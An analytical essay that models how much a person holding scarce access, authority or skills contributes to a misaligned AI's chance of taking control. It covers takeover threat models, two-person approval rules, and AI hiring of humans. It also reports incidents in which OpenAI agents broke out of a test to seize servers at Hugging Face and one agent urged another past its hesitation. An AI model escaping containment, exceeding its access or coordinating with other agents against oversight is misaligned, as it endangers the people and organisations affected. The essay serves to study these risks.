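# Estimating how much a well-placed person contributes to a misaligned AI's success

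## What is being estimated

A person's contribution to a misaligned AI's success is the difference their help makes to whether the AI succeeds. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Its success can mean several things, but by default it means that the AI gains lasting control against human wishes. This has never happened, so the figures in any estimate are judgements, not measurements. The arithmetic connecting them is ordinary, though, and philosophers have long applied it to people who help with something harmful and say the harm would have happened anyway.

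Suppose an AI looks likely to defeat any human effort to stop it and offers someone a reward for help. That person may reason that the AI will win anyway, so helping changes nothing and refusing only means losing the reward. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in older settings. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. It would be better if nobody did such work, but someone else will take the job if this applicant turns it down. Glover defends consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences matter to its morality. On that view, the excuse is valid whenever its factual claims are true. People who think complicity is wrong in itself can reject the excuse without calculating the effect of the help, but they may still want to know how much damage it does.

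The excuse conflates two factual claims that require different evidence: that the AI needs no people, and that it does not need this person. An AI that already runs its own factories and power stations might need nobody. If it needs a thousand workers and has millions to choose from, it needs people but no one in particular. The offer of a reward is only weak evidence that the AI needs people, since an AI that expects to own nearly everything, or that does not intend to deliver the reward, loses little by making promises to people it barely needs.

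A scarce human asset is something an AI needs, cannot readily supply itself and can get from only a few people. Examples include access, authority, presence in a certain place and a practised skill. A holder is a person who has such an asset. An insider is a holder whose asset is legitimate access to, or authority within, an organisation. The manager of a data centre is an insider, while a self-employed machinist with a rare skill is a holder but not an insider.

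### Needing people, and needing a particular person

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, gave one influential answer in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed an AI that can do only what a human working remotely from a computer can do. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky did not think the copies' lack of bodies would protect people, because they could recruit human allies with money, threats or a promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

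If Karnofsky is right, an AI needs people, at least for a time, but most of them are interchangeable, because billions of adults can sign a lease or carry a box. This argument does not cover everyone who might receive an offer, since his Cold Takes essay makes an exception for "key humans", such as political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, whose cooperation would give the AI more strategies.

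The opposite starting point is that physical and institutional work needs many willing people over a long time. New technology requires factories, raw materials, test programmes and know-how that workers gain only on the job. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, even with government funding and nobody trying to stop it. Keeping these people loyal is also a problem. Leaders who gained power over millions mostly did so through followers who believed in them, and if an AI relies on payments instead, governments could freeze its accounts. The AI could use a human figurehead to inspire followers, but it would then depend on that person.

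These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The case about factories and followers is an argument against the claim that the AI needs no people. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that the AI does not need this particular person, because a project can need ten thousand workers and still lose any one of them with little effect. Karnofsky's 2022 argument supports the ordinary recruit's excuse that the AI does not need them in particular, though Karnofsky grants that somebody has to do the work.

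A better source for the claim that the AI needs no people at all is Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined a world in which AI systems run the warehouses, factories and data centres, write most of the code, and do most of the monitoring and law enforcement. He thought that if all of those systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. They would not need to recruit anyone, because people would already have handed them the work. He expected AI to reach this position even in the futures he was optimistic about, where the systems would not try to take over. But he also said that if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on people at once, people would probably have been OK. The claim that the AI needs no people therefore depends on how far deployment has gone, and anyone who relies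 on it has to show that it has gone far enough.

Karnofsky's own view has become more conditional. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that people might make takeover very hard or basically impossible while AIs are at roughly human level. (By then he worked at the AI developer Anthropic, in which he has a large financial stake through his wife, a co-founder.) But he thought people would be in "a whole tonne of trouble" if nearly all AIs tried to take over, even for different reasons. He expected AIs to have trouble coordinating with each other, especially across companies. Humans would also have the advantages of starting with most of the resources and playing defence. He saw superior technology as the main thing that could overcome both advantages, so he found it very hard to imagine a takeover by AIs that do research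 and development worse than a good human team.

He was also less sure that an AI could talk strangers into helping. He argued that adding a million scientists to a field would speed it up, but adding a million persuasion experts to an election campaign would change few votes. He worried more about people becoming attached to AIs. If 1% or 10% of the population had an AI companion to which they were totally loyal, he thought human control would be in a much worse position. In February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Anthropic's safety rules, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think catastrophic risk from the AI systems of that day was high. That judgement does not cover how a contest with stronger systems would go.

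### The formula

The counterfactual contribution is the probability that the AI succeeds if the person helps, minus the probability that it succeeds if the person does not. A first version needs only three numbers: p1, the chance that the AI succeeds with a given role filled; p0, the chance that it succeeds with the role empty; and r, the replacement probability, which is the chance that someone else fills the role if this person refuses.

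If the person helps, the role is full and the chance of success is p1. If the person refuses, then with probability r a substitute steps in and the chance is still p1, and with probability 1 − r the role stays empty and the chance is p0. That averages to r × p1 + (1 − r) × p0. Subtracting this from p1 leaves

**(1 − r)(p1 − p0)**

A role that matters a good deal and is fairly easy to fill might have p1 = 0.5, p0 = 0.2 and r = 0.8. With the person's help, the AI's chance of success is 0.5. Without that help, it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. The person's contribution is the difference, six percentage points.

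Each claim in the excuse amounts to setting one of the factors to zero. If the AI needs no people, p1 equals p0 for every role, and if it does not need this person, r equals 1. Either equality would make the excuse true, but only if it holds exactly or very nearly. The contributions below, in percentage points, use the same formula with a large and a small gap between p1 and p0.

| Replacement probability r | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 0.05 |
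|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

"The AI will probably win anyway" is a weaker statement than either claim. It limits how much the person can contribute, but not to zero. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning without the person, the person can add at most ten percentage points, which would still be a large contribution.

Six percentage points is about one chance in seventeen. Few people would take money to expose one stranger to that risk of death, and here the risk falls on everyone. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that all humans could end up killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. With about eight billion people alive, a six-point chance of that outcome is equivalent, in expectation, to 480 million people suffering it. Even the smallest entry in the table, a twentieth of one point, is equivalent to four million.

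The small entries in the table are less trustworthy than the large ones. They depend entirely on whether r is 0.99 or 1, and nobody can reliably tell those apart. The estimate for a very replaceable person should therefore be a range whose lower end is zero or close to it. The excuse holds only if the top of the range is also near zero.

### What goes into the replacement probability

Most of the thinking about r comes from the ethics of career choice. The best-known philosophical treatment is William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). According to a critical reply from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, MacAskill argues that if an altruist does not take the Wall Street job, somebody else will, so it is better for the altruist to take it and give away much of the pay.

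The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted this idea and later retreated from it. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, observed that when somebody turns down a skilled job, often nobody fills it, because no suitable substitute is available. He also rejected the step from "someone else will do it" to "the harm I do directly doesn't matter" in most circumstances. As 80,000 Hours put it, the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it appears, which is what the factor 1 − r expresses.

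Todd was considering ordinary labour markets, with advertised posts and willing applicants. Here r tends to be lower, because few people hold a scarce asset and a substitute must be willing to do something most people would regard as a betrayal. But an AI with millions of copies can put far more effort into finding a substitute than any personnel department can, which tends to raise r.

A simple model shows how much turns on willingness. Suppose that n people hold the asset, that each would help with probability w, and that their choices are independent. Then the chance that at least one of the others steps in is

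r = 1 − (1 − w)^(n − 1)

If there are twenty holders and a tenth of the population is loyal to an AI companion, which is Karnofsky's higher figure, w is 0.1 and r is 0.86. With his lower figure of one in a hundred, r is 0.17. Both results assume that loyal users are as common among the holders as among everyone else. For the role in the example above, the contribution is about 4 points with the higher figure and about 25 with the lower one. Whether a key person is replaceable may therefore depend less on that person's talents than on how many colleagues an AI has already won over.

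Karnofsky has made a replaceability argument about AI companies themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposed that everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from the companies that build it. He said others would take the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow slightly. This argument supports a high r, though Karnofsky has an interest in the conclusion. It still implies that replacement would be incomplete, because he accepted that less total talent would mean slower progress.

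The formula treats a substitute as equal to the original, and this is often wrong. The substitute may be slower or worse placed. Or the substitute may already be working for the AI in another role, which then falls empty. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces such chains for charity jobs: whoever takes a position displaces someone, who may displace someone else somewhere else, and a full comparison adds a term for each move. Let d be the total loss in the AI's chance of success when it has to use the substitute. The contribution becomes

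(1 − r)(p1 − p0) + r × d

In the worked case, if using the substitute instead lowers the AI's chance of success by five points (d = 0.05), the person's contribution rises from 6 points to 10. When r is close to 1, the new term makes up almost all of the contribution. At r = 0.99, the first term gives 0.3 points and the second nearly 5. Even someone who is sure to be replaced can therefore contribute a good deal if the replacement is slightly worse. If the substitute would have done the job better, d is negative and the new term reduces the contribution. A clumsy helper may even lower the AI's chance of success.

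### Which outcome

So far the outcome has been the probability that the AI succeeds. Two people using the same formula will still disagree if one of them is instead estimating when it succeeds or how much harm it does.

If an AI will win in the end whatever anyone does, every contribution to its probability of success is zero, but a refusal can still delay it. If an empty role would delay the AI by a year and r is 0.8, one refusal delays it by an expected 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Karnofsky thinks a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have been less valuable than one now, because people would not have done much with the extra time. According to the summary of his interview, even a few months of access to human-level AI could provide "millions of person-years" of work, much of it on making later systems safe.

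If a delay gives people time to find a way to stop the AI, the assumption that it wins whatever anyone does no longer fully holds. For example, if people have a 10% chance per year of finding a way to stop it, 2.4 months of delay changes its probability of success by about two percentage points. An estimate should report either the change in probability or the months of delay, but not add the two together.

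Scale matters because an AI could succeed by confining humanity or by exterminating it. A helper might have no effect on whether the AI wins but a large effect on how many people die. The probability of success also ignores the harm from failed attempts. Suppose a helper leads the AI to make an attempt it would otherwise have skipped, the attempt has a 95% chance of failing, and a failure would kill a million people. The helper raises the chance of success by five percentage points, but that figure leaves out an expected 950,000 deaths from failure. Where effects like these are likely, expected harm is the better outcome to estimate, although it requires more guesswork. Otherwise, the probability of lasting control is the better choice because it is easier to argue about.

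### Compared with what

"If the person does not help" can mean that the person was never there, refuses and keeps quiet, or refuses and warns others. The estimate can differ by a factor of nine depending on which is meant.

Silent refusal gave a 0.44 chance of success, so the person's help contributed 6 points. If the person also raises the alarm, other holders become wary and r falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Defenders prepare, so the AI's chance falls to 0.4 with the role filled and to 0.1 with it empty. The chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, and helping adds 28 points compared with refusing and raising the alarm.

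If we compare against the person's absence, someone else would have held the post. If the AI would then have a 90% chance of getting the asset from somebody, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, and the person's contribution shrinks to 3 percentage points. The contribution could just as easily grow if the replacement would have been incorruptible and noticed what was going on.

Someone who has the job and has just received the offer can help, refuse quietly, or refuse and speak up. Quiet refusal is the best default baseline for measuring their contribution because it isolates the effect of the help. The value of a warning can be reported as a separate figure. A historian asking what difference it made that this person got the job would naturally use the person's absence as the baseline. That baseline is wrong for the person facing the offer, because never having been there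 is no longer an option.

In the example, that separate figure is 22 points, more than three times the effect of helping compared with refusing quietly. The numbers are invented, but the pattern makes sense when r is high. Refusal alone then does little because somebody else steps in, and a warning can make that less likely. Being replaceable is therefore a reason to speak up, though people who feel sure they are replaceable tend to treat it as a reason to go along.

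### When either of two people would suffice

Suppose two holders, A and B, both help the AI, and help from either would have been enough to guarantee its success. A's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the AI would have succeeded with B's help alone, and B's is zero for the same reason. Yet the AI would have failed if both had refused. Its success is overdetermined, meaning that it would still have happened if any one contributor had refused, but not if all of them had.

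Both zeros are correct, because neither A nor B made a difference given what the other did. But it is a mistake to add the zeros up and conclude that the two of them did nothing, when together they account for the whole result. The reply from the Uehiro Centre makes this complaint about bankers. It argues that, to undo the harm they caused, the people in the mortgage securitisation industry would together have to give more to charity than they ever made. Each of them may have been replaceable, but the damage still happened. Dividing a joint result among its contributors requires a different measure, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined.

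The excuse is strongest when the outcome is overdetermined, but only for people who know what the others are doing. Before the event, A does not know whether B will help. If A puts the chance at 0.8, then r is 0.8 and, with p1 and p0 as before, A's contribution is again six points. B may be making the same guess about A. Each is then treating the other's expected help as a fixed fact, when the other's choice may rest on the same excuse.

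The effect is larger with more holders. When each of the twenty holders is willing with probability 0.1, r is 0.86 and a single person contributes about 4 points. If half of the willing ones change their minds, w drops to 0.05, r drops to 0.62, and the same person contributes about 11 points. The replacement probability falls as fewer people accept the excuse.

Some philosophers go further and say that A should ask what happens if everyone who reasons like A acts as A does. For A and B, that means comparing both helping with neither helping, a difference of 30 points rather than six. Karnofsky calls this idea non-causal decision theory and rejects it for the race between AI companies. He says that too many of the competitors do not share his worries, so his decision to drop out would be almost no evidence about theirs. That reason applies less clearly to holders of the same scarce asset.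 They may have had the same training, work under the same rules and face the same offer with the same fears, so their choices could be much more alike than those of rival companies. Someone who thinks that A's and B's choices are in effect one choice has a reason to use 30 points instead of the six that A's act causes.

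## Listing the needed assets: access, credentials and authority

Few people could say offhand how replaceable a system administrator is to a misaligned AI, or how well the AI would do with nobody in that role. Listing the assets the AI needs breaks these guesses into smaller ones, which people who know the organisation can often make fairly well.

For each asset, the inventory records how many people hold it, how many of them must cooperate, how long a replacement takes and whether the AI can supply the asset itself. The number of holders affects the replacement probability r, and the replacement time matters most when estimating delay. If the AI can supply the asset itself, p0 is close to p1, no matter how few people hold it.

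The invented entries below describe a company of about 2,000 people that runs a large AI system. The replacement time is how long the AI would wait for someone else to do the same job if the first person refused.

| Role | Asset | Holders | How many must cooperate | Replacement time | Can the AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Credentials that control accounts and machines | 20 | 1, or 2 under a two-person rule | Days if a colleague is willing, months for a new hire | Often, on systems it can reach over a network |
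| Manager who approves releases | Authority to put a change into use | 3 | 1, plus whoever prepares the change | Months, unless another approver is willing | Only if the company lets an AI approve releases |
| Ordinary engineer | Permission to propose changes, knowledge of internal systems | 500 | 1, plus an approver | Hours | Mostly |
| Outside contractor | Access to one system for a limited task | 50 | 1, for that system only | Weeks | Often for remote work, rarely for work on site |

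If one holder in a hundred would help, the formula from the previous section gives an r of 0.99 for the engineer, 0.39 for the contractor, 0.17 for the administrator and 0.02 for the manager. The engineer therefore has a much better excuse than the manager, even if they are equally talented and tempted.

Job titles are a poor guide to these entries. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), lists six well-known American insiders. Two held senior positions, one at the FBI and one at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The others were an army intelligence analyst, a city's network engineer and two employees of government contractors. A contractor who looks after an agency's computers may hold the same assets as its administrators, and belongs in the administrator's row.

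### When a rule requires two people

Many organisations do not let one person make a sensitive change alone. Under such a rule, an AI with one willing helper cannot get the change made until it finds a second.

The earlier model, in which each of n holders is willing with probability w, extends to a rule that k of them must cooperate. One person's help then makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the others are willing. With fewer, the AI falls short even with this person's help. With more, it can do without this person. The contribution is

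**C(n − 1, k − 1) × w^(k − 1) × (1 − w)^(n − k) × (p1 − p0)**

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from the other n − 1. When k is 1, this is the earlier formula, (1 − r)(p1 − p0). The results below are for the twenty administrators, with a gap of 0.30 between p1 and p0.

| Share of holders who are willing | People required | Chance that enough are willing | One person's contribution |
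|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 88% | 4.1 points |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 61% | 8.6 points |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 18% | 24.8 points |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1.7% | 4.8 points |

The two-person rule always makes the AI's task harder, but it can raise or lower one person's contribution. If willing people are common, the rule makes each of them harder to do without, and the contribution doubles. If they are rare, a willing administrator will probably never find a partner, and the contribution falls by four fifths.

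The two people often come from different groups, such as an engineer who prepares a change and a manager who approves it. The smaller group then limits the AI's chance of finding both. If one person in ten is willing to help, the AI is almost certain to find a willing engineer among 500 but has only a 27% chance of finding a willing manager among three.

Both calculations assume that people fill both roles. If an AI prepares the change and a person only approves it, the two-person rule requires only one willing person. For the administrators, if one in a hundred is willing, that raises the chance of finding enough willing people from 1.7% to 18%.

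Willingness should also be read broadly enough to include unwitting help. The US government's definition of insider risk, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Two tired people who approve a change that neither understands satisfy the rule just as two conspirators would. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because whatever confused the first reviewer will probably confuse the second. The table therefore overstates how well the rule protects against mistakes.

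### Access that nobody agreed to give

The best recent evidence on whether an AI needs a helper to get access comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents from OpenAI took over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May 2026, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The researchers who examined this activity found no sign that it led to a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence connecting it to what happened in July.

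In July the agents broke into Hugging Face while taking an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control in several groups of machines. They reached dozens of servers, a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July the agents also got into OpenAI's internal networks, and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

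The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that OpenAI confirmed the figure.

No person is known to have helped on purpose, and OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". But people did help by accident. Fourteen of the exposed credentials allowed changes to the accounts they belonged to. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much that mattered.

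In the inventory, accidents like these can replace willing helpers. If each of a service's 100,000 users has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a working credential exposed, the chance that at least one is available is above 99.99%. No individual user then matters much, and the AI doesn't have to persuade any of them.

The incident is weaker evidence about a struggle for lasting control. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products, and a site built to accept files from strangers may be easier to enter than a closed network. But the model responsible for most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. An estimate that assumes only a human can provide ordinary network access is out of date.

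To account for this, let s be the chance that the AI gets the asset without any holder's cooperation. The gap between p1 and p0 is then multiplied by 1 − s, and so is the holder's contribution. If one administrator in a hundred is willing, a single administrator's help is worth 24.8 points when s is 0 and 7.4 points when s is 70%.

### Credentials, authority and trust

A credential, such as a password or a digital key, works for whoever has it, and if an AI copies one, the original holder may not know. Authority, by contrast, is other people's readiness to act on someone's decisions. It usually depends on trust, which a person builds over years and cannot hand over in a file. An AI with a manager's password might be able to issue an approval in the manager's name, but people would stop acting on the approval once somebody checked with the manager.

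The events at OpenAI show how the two assets interact. By 8 July the company had revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service they had been misusing, but this set the agents back very little, and they were back on the internet the same day. On 19 July a security alert led staff to start shutting down the test runs, and the company later quarantined the main model. By then the agents had administrator access to a cluster, but people still had the authority to stop the work, and their colleagues carried out that decision.

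The authority to stop an AI is only useful to people who know there is something to stop. AI agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their AI's role only after an outside safety group had found it.

Authority can also exist without control. Terry Childs, the network engineer among the six insiders, had legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network and for a time denied the city control over parts of it, even though the city had every right to run it. Credentials may be enough for an AI that needs to do one thing quickly, but to keep control for years, it needs people to go on obeying until it can do without their obedience.

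The inventory should therefore list credentials and authority separately, even when one person holds both. The administrator's credentials may have an s of 0.7, while their standing to tell colleagues that an alarm is false may have an s close to zero.

### What one employee could reach

A criminal case from October 2026 gives some idea of what belongs in the ordinary engineer's row. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he worked on the product team and that executives used the room.

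According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the employee had no authority to enter the room. He could move around the nearby offices and use a workplace tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the files that make up a trained AI), source code or customer data.

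An AI with access to the same workplace tool could look up a calendar itself, but it would need someone physically present to carry an object into a room. If the allegations are true, the engineer's own permissions may not have covered what he wanted to know, which would fit a company that keeps its most sensitive information from most of its staff. That inference is weak because the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI's statement also concerns what he did, and he may have had access to more than he tried to reach.

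OpenAI found the device on 30 September, a few days after it believes he planted it, and soon fired him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The case is still open. A judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

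Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from the case that AI companies should control employees' access more tightly. This would make the AI's task harder, but it would also make each person who still had access more important. If the imagined company cut its administrators from twenty to five, and one in a hundred administrators were willing to help the AI, the chance that any of them would help would fall from 18% to 5%. The contribution of one who did help would rise from 24.8 points to 28.8.

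### When the AI is already inside

An AI may not have to steal access or find a human who has it, because the organisation using the AI may already have granted that access. Pistillo and colleagues define an insider by two features, authorised access and the ability to do damage with it, and argue that AI models now have both. The US military runs models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents authorised to work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

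Companies also give AI systems inside access. At Meta, a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to work through a colleague's technical question, and as a result employees could see sensitive user data they had no permission to see. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes this as a blunder, and nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. The engineer was using a tool the company had provided, not helping an AI act against the company.

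The Apollo memorandum calls the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. This comparison is fair for access but too strong for authority. A model may be able to read a classified file but unable to give anyone orders. The memorandum's examples of sabotage and deception come mostly from tests designed to provoke them, and it acknowledges that models may behave differently in normal use.

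AI insiders also complicate the count of holders. Twenty agents running on the same model may all share one flaw, unlike twenty administrators, who each have their own motives. If one agent prepares a change and another approves it, the approval may not be an independent judgement. During the July break-in, when an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A second AI can be a useful check if it is independent, but the inventory should not count it as a second person.

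### How many people still stand in the way

AI companies have handed more software work to AI than any other kind, and their figures give a rough idea of how many people remain between an AI and a change to an important system. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Google DeepMind's figure sounds very different, with about 88% of its code changes still needing a human to steer them or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

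The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while DeepMind counted where people were involved. An engineer can steer a change without writing any of it, by telling an AI what to build and correcting the result. AI also wrote most of DeepMind's production code, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the AI's work.

People may still have checked the other 12% of DeepMind's changes, because a change that needs no steering can still need a person's approval. Google as a whole said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

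Human approval is a weaker check when there is much more code to review. According to Anthropic's filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers reviewed all of it in the same number of hours as before, they would spend less than a forty-fifth as much time on each line. Companies can also use AI to review code, which may catch more faults than a hurried person would. But a misaligned AI would then face fewer human obstacles than the number of approvers suggests.

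DeepMind's figure may also soon be out of date. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that by 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

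Most organisations have probably handed less over to AI than AI developers have. EconoTimes describes a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. A misaligned AI that needed a power company or a ministry might have to get past more people there than at an AI developer.

An estimate needs the share of changes to important systems that take effect without a person examining them, and none of these figures measures that. A company-wide average can be too high if AI handles thousands of harmless changes while the few dangerous ones require strict human approval, or too low if people look at nearly everything but leave one critical system unattended. The inventory should therefore count approvers for each system.

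The manager in the table is one of three approvers. If one holder in a hundred is willing and the gap is 0.30, the manager's help is worth about 29 points, provided the AI has everything else it needs. If the company then lets an AI approve routine releases, and there is a 90% chance that the release in question counts as routine, the manager's contribution falls to about 3 points, even though the manager's job title, password and two colleagues haven't changed.

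## Listing the needed assets: physical presence and practical skill

The manager can approve a release entirely on a screen, which is why one change of policy could make the manager so much less important. Other work requires someone to be physically present, for example to carry a spare part to a machine, or to have practical skill, such as knowing by feel how far to tighten the part. The phrase "an AI has no body", which people often use to sum this up, covers three different assets, and the number of people who hold each one ranges from billions to a handful.

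An AI needs a pair of hands for jobs that almost anyone nearby could do, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shopfront. It needs a trusted presence when a job requires someone, such as a technician with a data centre pass, whom others will let into a particular place and leave alone there. It needs a practised skill when a job requires an ability that people learn through repetition and can't fully write down. A repairer with a site pass offers all three, but each has its own replacement probability.

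### Any pair of hands

An AI can already hire people openly. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search profiles, post jobs and pay the people who do them. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that such sites let AI agents act in the physical world before advanced robots exist.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February and classified them by how the poster had connected to the site. Posters used the ordinary web page for 204 listings and channels built for software for the other 99, about a third. That share is only a rough guide to how many AIs were hiring, because a person can use a software channel and an AI can operate a web page. Some of the 99 do look automated. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another,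 named Clawdia, posted a job for someone to stand at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

Two coders also read every listing separately and judged whether it posed a security risk. They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then sorted the risky listings into six kinds, including impersonation and referral fraud.

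Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars each. More than a third of the listings paid under $10. The median listing still drew 29 applications, but the posters had filled only 0.8% of the 12,049 places they advertised. One of the two researchers applied for a small job, did the task and sent proof, but was never told the application had succeeded and was never paid. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, a WIRED reporter also earned nothing after spending two days on the site and offering to work for $5 an hour.

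So in February the site had enough applicants but too few serious employers. But the data cover only two weeks, and more than half of the listings date from launch week, when many people were presumably trying the site because it was new. Mehta and Deshkumar also couldn't see private messages between posters and workers.

The number of profiles is an even weaker guide to how many people an AI could call on. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. That count presumably includes the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary, who signed up "mostly out of curiosity". If one profile in a hundred belongs to someone who would reliably turn up, that leaves about 7,900 people, or fewer than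 80 per country on average. Most towns would have nobody, so an AI that needed a parcel moved would probably do better with a courier firm.

A remote employer also has to check that the work was done. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined what evidence job posters require. The sample was 981 listings found in searches on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Two coders labelled each listing, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 listings that advertised an actual task, 48.5% called for physical action, 57.8% for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photograph and 30.9% for something that identified the worker. Physical action was required in 75.0% of listings from posters labelled "agent" or "bot", compared with 44.7% from posters labelled "human". But the 72 "agent" or "bot" listings came from only 20 poster names, and nobody had verified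 the labels.

These advertisements show what an absent employer thinks it needs to check, but not whether anyone did the work, and the employers had already cancelled 404 of the 779. A photograph can settle only some of what needs checking, because it can prove that a sign is on a wall but not that the person who put it there told nobody.

Small risks of error and exposure add up when a job has many parts. Suppose a plan needs ten errands and a stranger does each one correctly with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten go right is only 35%. Hiring three strangers for each errand raises that to 99% and costs about $750 at the median price. But if each stranger has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, the chance that at least one tells rises from 18% with ten people to 45% with thirty. People are easy to find and cheap to hire for jobs that look harmless on their own,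 but they are much less dependable for a long plan that has to stay unnoticed.

### Robots beside hired hands

An AI that uses a robot doesn't have to persuade a person to help or risk that person reporting it. Robots therefore raise s, defined in the previous section as the chance that the AI gets the asset without any holder's cooperation.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on a repetitive job, with models built for robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) instead tested general-purpose language models, giving them control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

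The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the tasks differ and one of the robots existed only in software. But the simulated result may matter more for this inventory, because it suggests that an AI would not need to be a specialist robot controller to make some use of any robots it could reach.

Neither success rate is high enough for long jobs without help. A robot that completes each step with probability 0.96 would finish a 20-step job 44% of the time. At 0.61, it would finish a five-step job about 8% of the time. In a factory, a worker can pick up a dropped part, so an error delays the job by a few seconds. A robot working with no people around would need to recover from its own mistakes and eventually get itself repaired.

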